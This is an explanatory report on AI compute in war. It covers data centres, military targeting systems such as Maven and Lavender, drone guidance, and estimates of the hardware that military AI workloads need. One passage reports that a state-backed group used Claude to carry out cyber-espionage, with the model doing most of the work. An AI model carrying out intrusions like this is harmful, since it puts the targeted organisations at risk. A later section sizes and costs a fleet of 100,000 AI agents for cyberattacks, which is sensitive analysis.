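# AI Compute in War: Its Military Uses, Attacks on It, and How Civilian Technologies Are Turned to Harm

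## What is AI compute, and what does "dual-use" mean?

AI compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models, and the term also covers the chips and data centres that supply it. Companies and public services use it for tasks such as chatbots, translation and fraud checks. Armed forces use it to merge sensor data and pick out possible targets, and they often rent it from the same companies that serve civilian customers. On 1 March 2026, drones struck three data centres in the Gulf that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), this was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

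Compute is therefore useful in war and vulnerable to attack. It is also one of many civilian technologies, including chemicals and aircraft, that people have used to cause harm, though some far more than others.

### Accelerators

Most computers do their work on a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip that carries out calculations largely in sequence. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeating nearly identical multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. Accelerators are chips designed for that arithmetic. The best known is the graphics processor, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images. *AI chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the speed of accelerators to a few design choices. They do many calculations at once,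 round numbers more coarsely so that each calculation takes fewer transistors, and get data from memory faster. These choices also make accelerators inefficient at most other jobs.

Few companies supply AI accelerators. Nvidia designs most of those now in use and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), though AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a database of large AI sites, finds that Google fills its data centres with its own chips and Amazon does much the same, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's.

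### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run a batch of data (for a language model, mostly text) through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and calculate the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. They make the adjustments and repeat the process with the next batch, often for weeks. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the chips run a user's question through the model to produce an answer.

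No single machine can train a large model in a useful amount of time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a large model from xAI. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of accelerator chips. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. All the groups must combine their gradients before any can update its copy, so groups that finish early wait for the slowest. Other schemes split the model itself, putting different layers, or even parts of one multiplication, on different chips, which must exchange results many times within a single step. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, that communication can take up a significant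 fraction of training time and sometimes becomes the main bottleneck.

That is why developers want their training chips side by side. *Thomson* (2026), written by the team that trained the Thomson model, reports that the shortage was of connected machines available in one location, not of accelerators on the market, and that capacity scattered over several sites was no substitute.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running inference, so even "training" now includes a good deal of inference. The sandboxes, the sealed software environments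 where a model can try out actions, did not need to be close together, and the team ran them on more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions of the world.

Developers strongly prefer to put a whole training run in one place, but physics does not require it. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, at distances that neither company has published. Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would draw ten gigawatts in total and be connected by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fibre. It assumes about 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or 4.8 seconds each, and allows a quarter of a second per update for traffic between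 sites. A signal needs only about 24 milliseconds to travel the full length of the fibre. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters takes up most of the rest of that quarter-second, and requires a link of six petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

The same researchers expect companies to stay with giant single campuses for as long as they can find the power, because long links add points of failure and each extra site needs its own permits. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by a network engineer, rates training as the least portable kind of AI work. The two positions are close, because Epoch AI's scheme requires fibre and sites built beforehand and offers no way to spread a running job across sites at short notice. A developer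 can restart a job elsewhere, and the Thomson team moved between regions several times to follow free capacity, but each move depended on another large, connected cluster being available there.

Inference is much easier to spread across sites because each user's question can be processed separately. An operator can put copies of a model on many machines in many cities and send each question to whichever machine is free. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and power grids, contrasts live services such as conversational assistants with jobs such as transcribing video, which can be delayed with little harm. It also describes a possible future in which inference moves into thousands of small sites near its users.

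Sources disagree on how close inference hardware must be to its users. Cruzes argues that inference has to run close to demand to answer quickly. Epoch AI's figures suggest that distance matters little for language models, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. Distance matters more for a self-driving vehicle, which cannot wait on a distant server at a junction. An army could therefore rent a language model on another continent to summarise reports, but a machine that has to react in a fraction of a second needs its chips close by or on board.

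### The parts of a data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of accelerators and the equipment that powers and cools them. These chips sit in server halls, in upright cabinets called racks. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs and stands a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI reports that it draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data centre.

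Network links join the chips, and they are much slower over longer distances. On the machines that trained Beam, each GPU could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack. The rate between racks was 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. Fibre connects the halls to one another and the site to the outside world.

AI data centres get their power from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of these generators. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and Cruzes estimates that air cannot remove it once a rack draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. AI sites therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Cooling and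 other overheads add 20–50% to the power the computers use, according to Epoch AI.

A large data center is very hard to hide because its cooling plant has to stand in the open, where satellites can photograph it. Sites range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city, to over 1,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, in a finding from September 2026, that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

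A data centre can stop working without any damage to its chips, because they can't run without electricity or cooling. The division into parts also matters to lawyers. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, divide a data centre into its buildings and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. They consider separately whether the law allows an enemy to attack each part.

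### Regions, availability zones and shared machines

Cloud providers rent out computing from their data centres. AWS, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the West. Providers group their sites so that one breakdown does not take every customer offline. An AWS region is a physical location with several availability zones, according to AWS's *Global infrastructure*. Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections.

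AWS's *Availability Zones* describes the spacing of zones in a region as a compromise. They lie up to about 100 km apart, far enough that a single local disaster should not reach two of them, but close enough to copy data between them as it changes, with a delay of a few milliseconds. AWS designs them against shared failures of utility power, water and fibre, and against earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but does not list military attack. Customers must design their own applications to run in several zones, and a customer who keeps everything in one zone loses it all when that zone fails.

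Unrelated customers in the same zone share hardware. Software divides a physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves for its user like a separate computer. This keeps the provider's costs down because some customers can use the hardware while others are idle. Sharing is the default on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* states that several accounts may use the same physical server. A customer can pay for a server that no other account uses, but may still share the building, generators and cooling plant with other customers. A bank and an army can rent from the same provider, in the same hall, without knowing about each other.

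Outsiders know even less, so documented cases are rare. In 2025, the *Guardian* alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, was storing data from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the newspaper's account and had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that the evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Although this evidence comes from Microsoft's own review, it establishes that a military at war kept data in commercial data centres in another country.

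### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, an item is "dual-use" if it could serve both civilian and military purposes. Governments require a licence to sell certain civilian goods abroad because a buyer might put them to military use. Alcala and Nasu discuss the example of a 3D printer, which can make a prosthetic limb or a part for a fighter jet, depending on the file. Similarly, the same AI accelerator can help train a model that reads medical scans or one that picks out vehicles in drone footage. An item is dual-use even if nobody has misused it, so the term also covers GPUs that have never left the warehouse.

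In writing on the law of war, a "dual-use object" is something that civilians and a military both use. The textbook example is a bridge that carries commuters and tanks, though a bridge would not appear on an export-control list of dual-use goods. A data centre that works only for a bank is full of dual-use technology, but it becomes a dual-use object only when an army starts running work there.

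Alcala and Nasu nevertheless call the phrase "dual-use object" misleading, because the law divides objects only into military objectives, which a party to a war may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. An object that meets the legal test for a military objective counts as one even if it still serves civilians. They prefer "dual-purpose" for an object with military potential that no army is yet using, and they argue that such an object can sometimes meet the test as well. On that view, a data centre might lose its protection before any armed force had used it.

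Neither meaning of "dual-use" measures harm, and a technology may count as dual-use for decades while hardly anyone abuses it. Comparing AI with earlier technologies therefore requires looking at the degree of exploitation, which covers how many actors put a technology to harmful use, how often they do so, and how much damage results. These quantities can differ widely. Vast numbers of swindlers send fraudulent emails every day, but the typical message does no damage. Only one state has ever used nuclear weapons in war, twice in August 1945, and it killed more than 100,000 people. A single score would hide this difference, so any claim that one technology is "more exploited" than another must specify whether it refers to the number of users, the frequency or the damage.

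Once an army relies on a data centre to sort its intelligence or propose its targets, the enemy gains something by destroying it, and every other customer there is put at risk too. The ICT4Peace foundation argues in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that commercial clouds become more plausible targets as they support more military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees a real risk that warring parties will treat technology companies' infrastructure, and even their staff, as military objectives. In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), it asks states to keep military and civilian systems apart where feasible. Attackers may not wait for proof of military use. Seven weeks after the strikes on the three data centres in the Gulf, UNIDIR knew of no public information that could show whether they had been contributing to military operations.

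## What do armed forces use AI compute for?

Armed forces use AI compute for much of what companies use it for, such as sorting data, recognising objects in pictures, translating and writing code. They also use it to choose targets, through decision-support systems that sort intelligence and propose options to a human commander. The best documented of these is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

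The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early contractor but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and Palantir took its place. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO allies use it too.

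### From sensor to strike

A target usually enters the system as sensor data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns or intercepted signals. In 2024 the version of the system used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Analysts cannot look at all of this data. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. The weak points at this stage are physical. Clouds can hide the ground, jammers can cut the link to a drone, and a camera may be pointed at the wrong place.

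Next, a computer-vision model looks for objects such as tanks and missile launchers. It has learned what they look like from many labelled pictures, and it draws a yellow box on the user's screen around anything that resembles one. The model can run on a chip aboard the drone, which then only needs to send back the detections. It can also run on servers at a base or in a distant data centre if the link can carry the full video. Human analysts are supposed to confirm each detection.

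Detection models make mistakes, especially on scenes unlike those they were trained on. The journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's model did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are two years older than the war in Iran, and the models have probably improved since, but they are among the few public accuracy rates for Maven.

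The software then fuses the detection with other records about the same place on one map, so an analyst can see radar data, satellite images and old intelligence files on a single building together. This saves a lot of time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Fusion happens on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. It can fail even when no model makes an error, because a false entry in one database looks as reliable on the map as a true one.

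On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes what went wrong, based on accounts from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017 and a painted playground by 2018. One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the site went into Maven as a military facility.

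Once the data are fused, commanders can ask Maven for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by importance. According to CSIS, large language models let users ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, with coordinates and a ranking. The language models run on classified servers and need far more hardware than a detector on a drone. They also make different errors from vision models, which may mistake a lorry for a launcher. A language model can write a fluent summary that its sources do not support, and a hurried reader is unlikely to notice.

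The Minab site came out of this process as a recommended target for the first day, and people then had to approve it. In American practice, approval involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. In recent years it had also routinely involved a team that checks for civilians nearby. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. The investigators also said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though it is unclear why.

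Once a commander approves a target, the software recommends a weapon. It compares the aircraft, ships and missile batteries in range by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user orders the attack from the same screen. Pentagon staff previously moved the information between eight or nine systems by hand. Recommending a weapon is a fairly ordinary optimisation problem and takes little computing power, but it relies on accurate data about friendly forces. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said the Iran war showed that the department needs a better view of its munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

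*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after a strike, Maven also processes reports of the damage and can draw up a new target list within minutes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, points out in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that if the report records only that the missile hit the intended coordinates, an attack on the wrong building will count as a success. He thinks the largest risk is that no one will check the result afterwards.

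### A thousand targets in a day

Maven became famous because American forces struck at least 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attacks on Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The claim is about targets that the United States hit with Maven's help, and it doesn't show how many of them a model found. The Washington Post's sources spoke of hundreds of possible targets from Maven and Claude, so a large share could have come from files that human analysts had built up over the years, as the Minab entry did. The software may have contributed more to planning the strikes than to finding the targets, since each of a thousand targets needs a weapon, an aircraft or ship, and a time.

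Estimates of how much labour this saves vary enormously:

| Claim | Who makes it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold more targets struck in a day | CSIS | The opening of the Iran war with the period before Maven |
| Fivefold faster targeting from language models, on top of tenfold from computer vision | An unnamed official at the agency that ran Maven's vision models | Speed with and without the models |
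| About 20 staff doing the work of more than 2,000 | An assessment that CSIS quotes | An exercise series in 2023–24 with a real targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war |
| One person for four hours in place of 50 people for two weeks | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | Planning 1,000 strikes in a day, now and earlier |

Sankar's figure comes from a television interview summarised in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, it works out at roughly 4,000 hours of work cut to four, a thousandfold saving claimed by the company that sells the product. The comparison with 2003 is more modest and more careful, but it is based on an exercise, which is easier than a war. None of the four figures measures accuracy. A targeting cell that worked a hundred times faster with the same error rate would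 make a hundred times as many mistakes in a day.

Accounts differ on whether the software contributed to the deaths at Minab. In March the New York Times quoted officials who thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In September the investigators who spoke to the Los Angeles Times listed overreliance on Maven as one of several causes, along with old intelligence, a compressed schedule and the missing civilian-harm review. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar called the claim about overreliance inaccurate.

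These accounts are mostly consistent. People made the false record and failed to correct it, and the software quickly passed it to others who had little time and, in some cases, trusted the tool too much. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. It is much harder to say whether a slower process would have saved the children. The database had been wrong for years before the rush, but the Pentagon had just cut the check that might have caught the error. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with that work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some anomalies, which suggests that a machine could have helped here if anyone had asked for it earlier.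 By late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so all of this rests on anonymous officials.

### Lavender, Gospel and twenty seconds

Israel's army was using AI to produce targets on a large scale in Gaza more than two years before the Iran war. Two of its systems have become widely known: Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. In November 2023, the army described Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI could generate 100 in a day.

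Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972. According to Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Officers reportedly did little to check its choices, even though they knew it was right only about 90% of the time. Longreads (2024), which reprints part of Abraham's article, quotes one source who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

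At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 205 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of them were wrong, the list contained some 3,700 people with no real connection to an armed group. According to Abraham's sources, the 90% accuracy figure comes from a check of only a few hundred names, and nobody outside the army can say how well that sample represented the rest. Even someone correctly identified as linked to Hamas is not necessarily a lawful target, because they may not have a fighting role.

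The Israeli army disputes the account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. According to The Conversation, the army also says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Fortune notes that Abraham's sources are anonymous and that it could not confirm what they said. The sources' detailed accounts and the army's statement of its rules can both be accurate, because officers may skip a required examination under pressure. +972 Magazine itself stresses that the systems are not fully autonomous weapons, because an officer approves each strike.

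Nobody has published a comparable figure for how long American commanders spent on each approval. The Los Angeles Times reports that with Maven, work on target lists that once took hours was done largely in minutes, but that covers only preparing the list. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives an average of one every 86 seconds, which doesn't measure review time either, because many people worked in parallel and could have approved the targets days earlier.

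Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war, defends the tools, saying they sift data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy. He has said that humans always make the final decision on what to strike. Critics worry that this human approval may mean little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House told a newspaper that approval could become a formality. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London think tank, describes the same danger arising as AI tools become normal across military work. The steps at Minab show how this can happen even when every required person signs off, because each may assume that someone checked earlier in the chain.

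### Guidance on board drones

Maven and Lavender help people choose targets, and on the front in Ukraine AI also helps steer drones. Small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and that link tends to break in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low and comes close to enemy jammers. Ukrainian firms therefore sell small modules with a camera and a processor. The pilot marks a target while the link still works. The module then compares each video frame with the one before to find where the target has moved, and steers towards it without further help.

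Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's military technology at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures come from people who build and fly the drones, and presumably reflect good conditions. A guidance module can lose a vehicle behind smoke or trees, or lock on to the wrong object, and nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost.

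In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, contained a small Nvidia computer and could navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds, because they point to failures in export control, but it has published photographs of the parts.

These drones need a data centre only while developers train the model. They carry all the compute they use in flight, so bombing a data centre would not stop a drone already on its way. Checking is also a more serious problem for their makers. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

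### Translation, supplies and cyber operations

Most military use of AI probably doesn't involve weapons. Intelligence services collect far more speech and text than their linguists can process, and language and speech models can transcribe and translate it in bulk. This work suits a commercial cloud because it involves enormous files and can usually wait.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israel's army used Microsoft's cloud to store, transcribe and translate intercepted messages, and that its use of AI services there had risen to nearly 200 times the pre-war level by March 2024. An Israeli officer told the agency about errors. The Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher also means "payment", and in one case both the software and the person checking it initially got the meaning wrong. Another file tied a large group of people in Gaza to militants because of a spreadsheet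 titled "finals", which turned out to be a list of pupils sitting an exam. Translation happens early in the targeting process, so a mistake there can reach a targeting officer as a fact. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The reporting does not establish that Lavender or Gospel ran on commercial machines.

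Armed forces also use AI to manage supplies, though the Pentagon says this use is less advanced than the tactical ones. Stanley says that Maven is spreading into logistics, supply chains, unit readiness and budgets. At the conference that Harper covered, he said the department was very good at the tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data back to the factories, which it needed to do to plan for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Maven also has a tool that helps work out whether a secret document may go to a partner country, one of the slowest jobs in any alliance. A language model searches the disclosure policies and helps to process the requests.

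In cyber operations, an AI model can carry out an attack as well as plan it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets in several countries, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decisions in each operation. The model also produced false results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output. All of this comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own service, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

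Where the computing took place mattered in this case. According to Anthropic, the attackers used a commercial service, so their computing ran on machines that an American company controlled, and Anthropic could end the operation by closing the accounts. It could not have done so if the group had run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware.

### Whose computers?

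The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which it awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon can spend up to $9 billion across all four companies, which compete for individual orders and are each guaranteed only a token minimum. An earlier plan would have given a single provider up to $10 billion, but the Pentagon abandoned it in 2021 after Amazon challenged the award to Microsoft in court. The newer contract covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and equipment that troops can take into the field.

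Cloud providers keep secret data in separate, closed-off regions that only government customers can use. Less sensitive work can run much closer to that of ordinary customers, as it did for the Israeli unit whose Azure storage was in the Netherlands.

James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said in September that compute was one of the department's biggest challenges because the department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre. He wants Congress to pay for a programme called AI Arsenal, under which the government would own data centres and contractors would run them. The programme would also put computing power in the regions where the United States expects to fight, some of it in containers close to the troops.

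Classified networks limit the choice of models too. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to these networks, and for more than a year Claude was the only leading model available in Maven. That dependence became a problem in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the company's limits on military use. On 27 February, a day before the attack on Iran, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

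The military kept using Anthropic's Claude for more than seven months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that Claude was still supporting operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped. Officials had said in September that they expected to move all classified work to other models by then (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven now runs on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which the Pentagon can host on its own machines. Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the change had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown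 University, says the delay shows that such deeply embedded software is hard to remove. Both may be right, since a replacement can work well after a long and difficult installation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that it will never again rely on a single model.

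## How much compute does military AI need, and does more of it bring an advantage?

Most of the military tasks described so far need little compute. A drone that follows a vehicle needs a small fraction of the computing power of one data-centre chip, while training a leading model takes about 100,000 chips. Armed forces rarely publish how much hardware a task takes, so estimates have to combine assumptions about the workload with speeds measured on civilian systems.

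### Five workloads

If a drone's detector needs 100 billion arithmetic operations for an image 640 pixels square, which is typical of a mid-sized commercial detector, and processes 30 images a second, it needs 3 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely sustain their rated speed, so a reasonable allowance is a chip rated at three times that, or 9 trillion. *Together with SGLang* (2025), from LMSYS, an open research group that builds software for running language models, lists the rated speed of Nvidia's H20 as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The drone would need about 3% of the capacity of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

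A military that watched the video of 1,000 such drones at once would need about 30 H20s, or five H800s, a faster Nvidia chip rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second. Detecting small objects requires full-resolution images, though, and for 4K video that means processing 20 times as many pixels. The total would then be about 90 H800s, or a dozen servers with eight chips each. Checking one frame a second instead of 30 would reduce it to three chips, so the compute needed depends heavily on the resolution and frame rate an army chooses.

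For language models the unit of work is the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The calculation is a single division:

servers needed = tokens per second required ÷ tokens per second per server

Suppose a model reads 100 documents of 2,000 tokens about each of 1,000 targets in a day. That is 200 million tokens, or about 2,300 a second. A server that handled 10,000 tokens a second could do the job with less than a quarter of its capacity.

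Measured speeds are higher. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a large Chinese open-weight model on servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. Some servers only read input, at 52,300 tokens a second each, and others only wrote output, at 22,300. At that reading speed, one server would read all the target files in 64 minutes. An H20 server, which read 16,500 tokens a second in the other LMSYS test, would take about three and a half hours.

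Models take longer to write a token than to read one. Writing a 500-token summary of every document would add 37 minutes on an H100 server, and reasoning at length first, using 5,000 tokens per document, would add more than six hours. Even then, two servers could finish the job in a morning.

Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, need far more compute. If 100,000 of them looked for weaknesses in an enemy's networks and each wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would write 5 million a second. That would take 500 servers at the assumed 10,000 tokens a second each, 225 at the LMSYS writing speed, or 878 H20 servers, which wrote 5,700 tokens a second each.

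Those numbers leave out the compute an agent needs to read program code, error messages and its own earlier notes. In one day of early 2025, the service run by DeepSeek, the company behind that model, read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). It had stored results for 56% of the input and did not have to process that part again. If the agents read and wrote in the same proportions, they would need about 150 more H100 servers, for a total of about 375. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reproduces the company's document, gives an average of 227 servers in use, each with eight H800s. On average, each server therefore wrote about 8,600 tokens a second while also handling its share of the reading. At that rate, the agents would need roughly 580 servers.

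But DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, not 50. An operator can process many requests together, which makes the best use of the chips, or fewer at a time, which gives each user a faster answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treat this trade-off as basic to every system that serves models. In Nvidia's own figures for its older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a chip produced 1,253 tokens a second with no time limit and 556 when it had to serve users live. At the live rate, 100,000 agents would need about 1,125 servers. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra, they would need around 1,700 GPUs, which fit in 24 racks.

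The round figure of 500 servers is therefore about right, give or take a factor of two or so. It could be too high, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs, or too low, because the strongest models may be much larger than DeepSeek's. There is no public record of how many tokens a real cyber operation uses.

Training a frontier model takes more compute than any other job. The Beam run described earlier used about 10,500 GPUs in its longest phase, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts leading American training runs at roughly 100,000.

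| Task | Assumed load | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on one drone | 30 small images a second | About 3% of an H20 |
| Video from 1,000 drones | 30 frames a second each | 5 H800s for small images, about 90 for 4K |
| Language model reading files on 1,000 targets | 200 million tokens a day | One H100 server for about an hour |
| 100,000 cyber agents | 5 million tokens written a second | 225 to 1,125 H100 servers |
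| Training a frontier model | One run | About 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers |

Most of Maven's work therefore falls in the first three rows. An army that wants only those uses could manage with a few dozen servers, plus spares and a second site. It would need a frontier-scale data centre only if it trained its own large models.

### The case for compute

People who think compute will decide military advantage are mostly looking at the last two rows. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the argument most clearly. On a hard technical problem whose solution is easy to check, an AI agent may be far less likely than a good team of experts to succeed on any one attempt, but each attempt costs little. If each has one chance in a thousand, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The paper concludes that strategic advantage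 may come to depend less on scarce, highly trained people than on abundant compute.

The argument that more compute brings an advantage is much stronger for hacking and weapons design than for targeting. More compute allows more attempts, which helps when it is easy to tell which ones worked. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a method of breaking into a computer works, and an engineer can test steering software in a simulator thousands of times a night. It is harder to check whether the people in a building are soldiers, so more attempts at that question produce more answers without showing which is right.

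Cost also favours an attacker that uses many agents. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each GPU in 2025. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's Next Billion-Dollar AI Customer Could Be the Pentagon* relays a report that Anthropic agreed to lease 325,000 GPUs for about $1.25 billion a month, or a little over $5 an hour each. At those prices, 500 servers would cost between $190,000 and $500,000 a day. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 puts the price of a Tomahawk missile at about $2.6 million, including support costs. That would pay for 100,000 agents to run on those servers for between five days and two weeks.

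Speed is the second part of the case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI hacking systems that are faster and cheaper than people could greatly expand a military's capacity for cyberattacks, and that battlefields produce more data than commanders can absorb unaided. It also warns that at such speeds a small machine error could start a war before anyone could intervene. UNIDIR expects the amount of sensor data to keep growing, and says only commercial cloud providers can currently handle computing on that scale.

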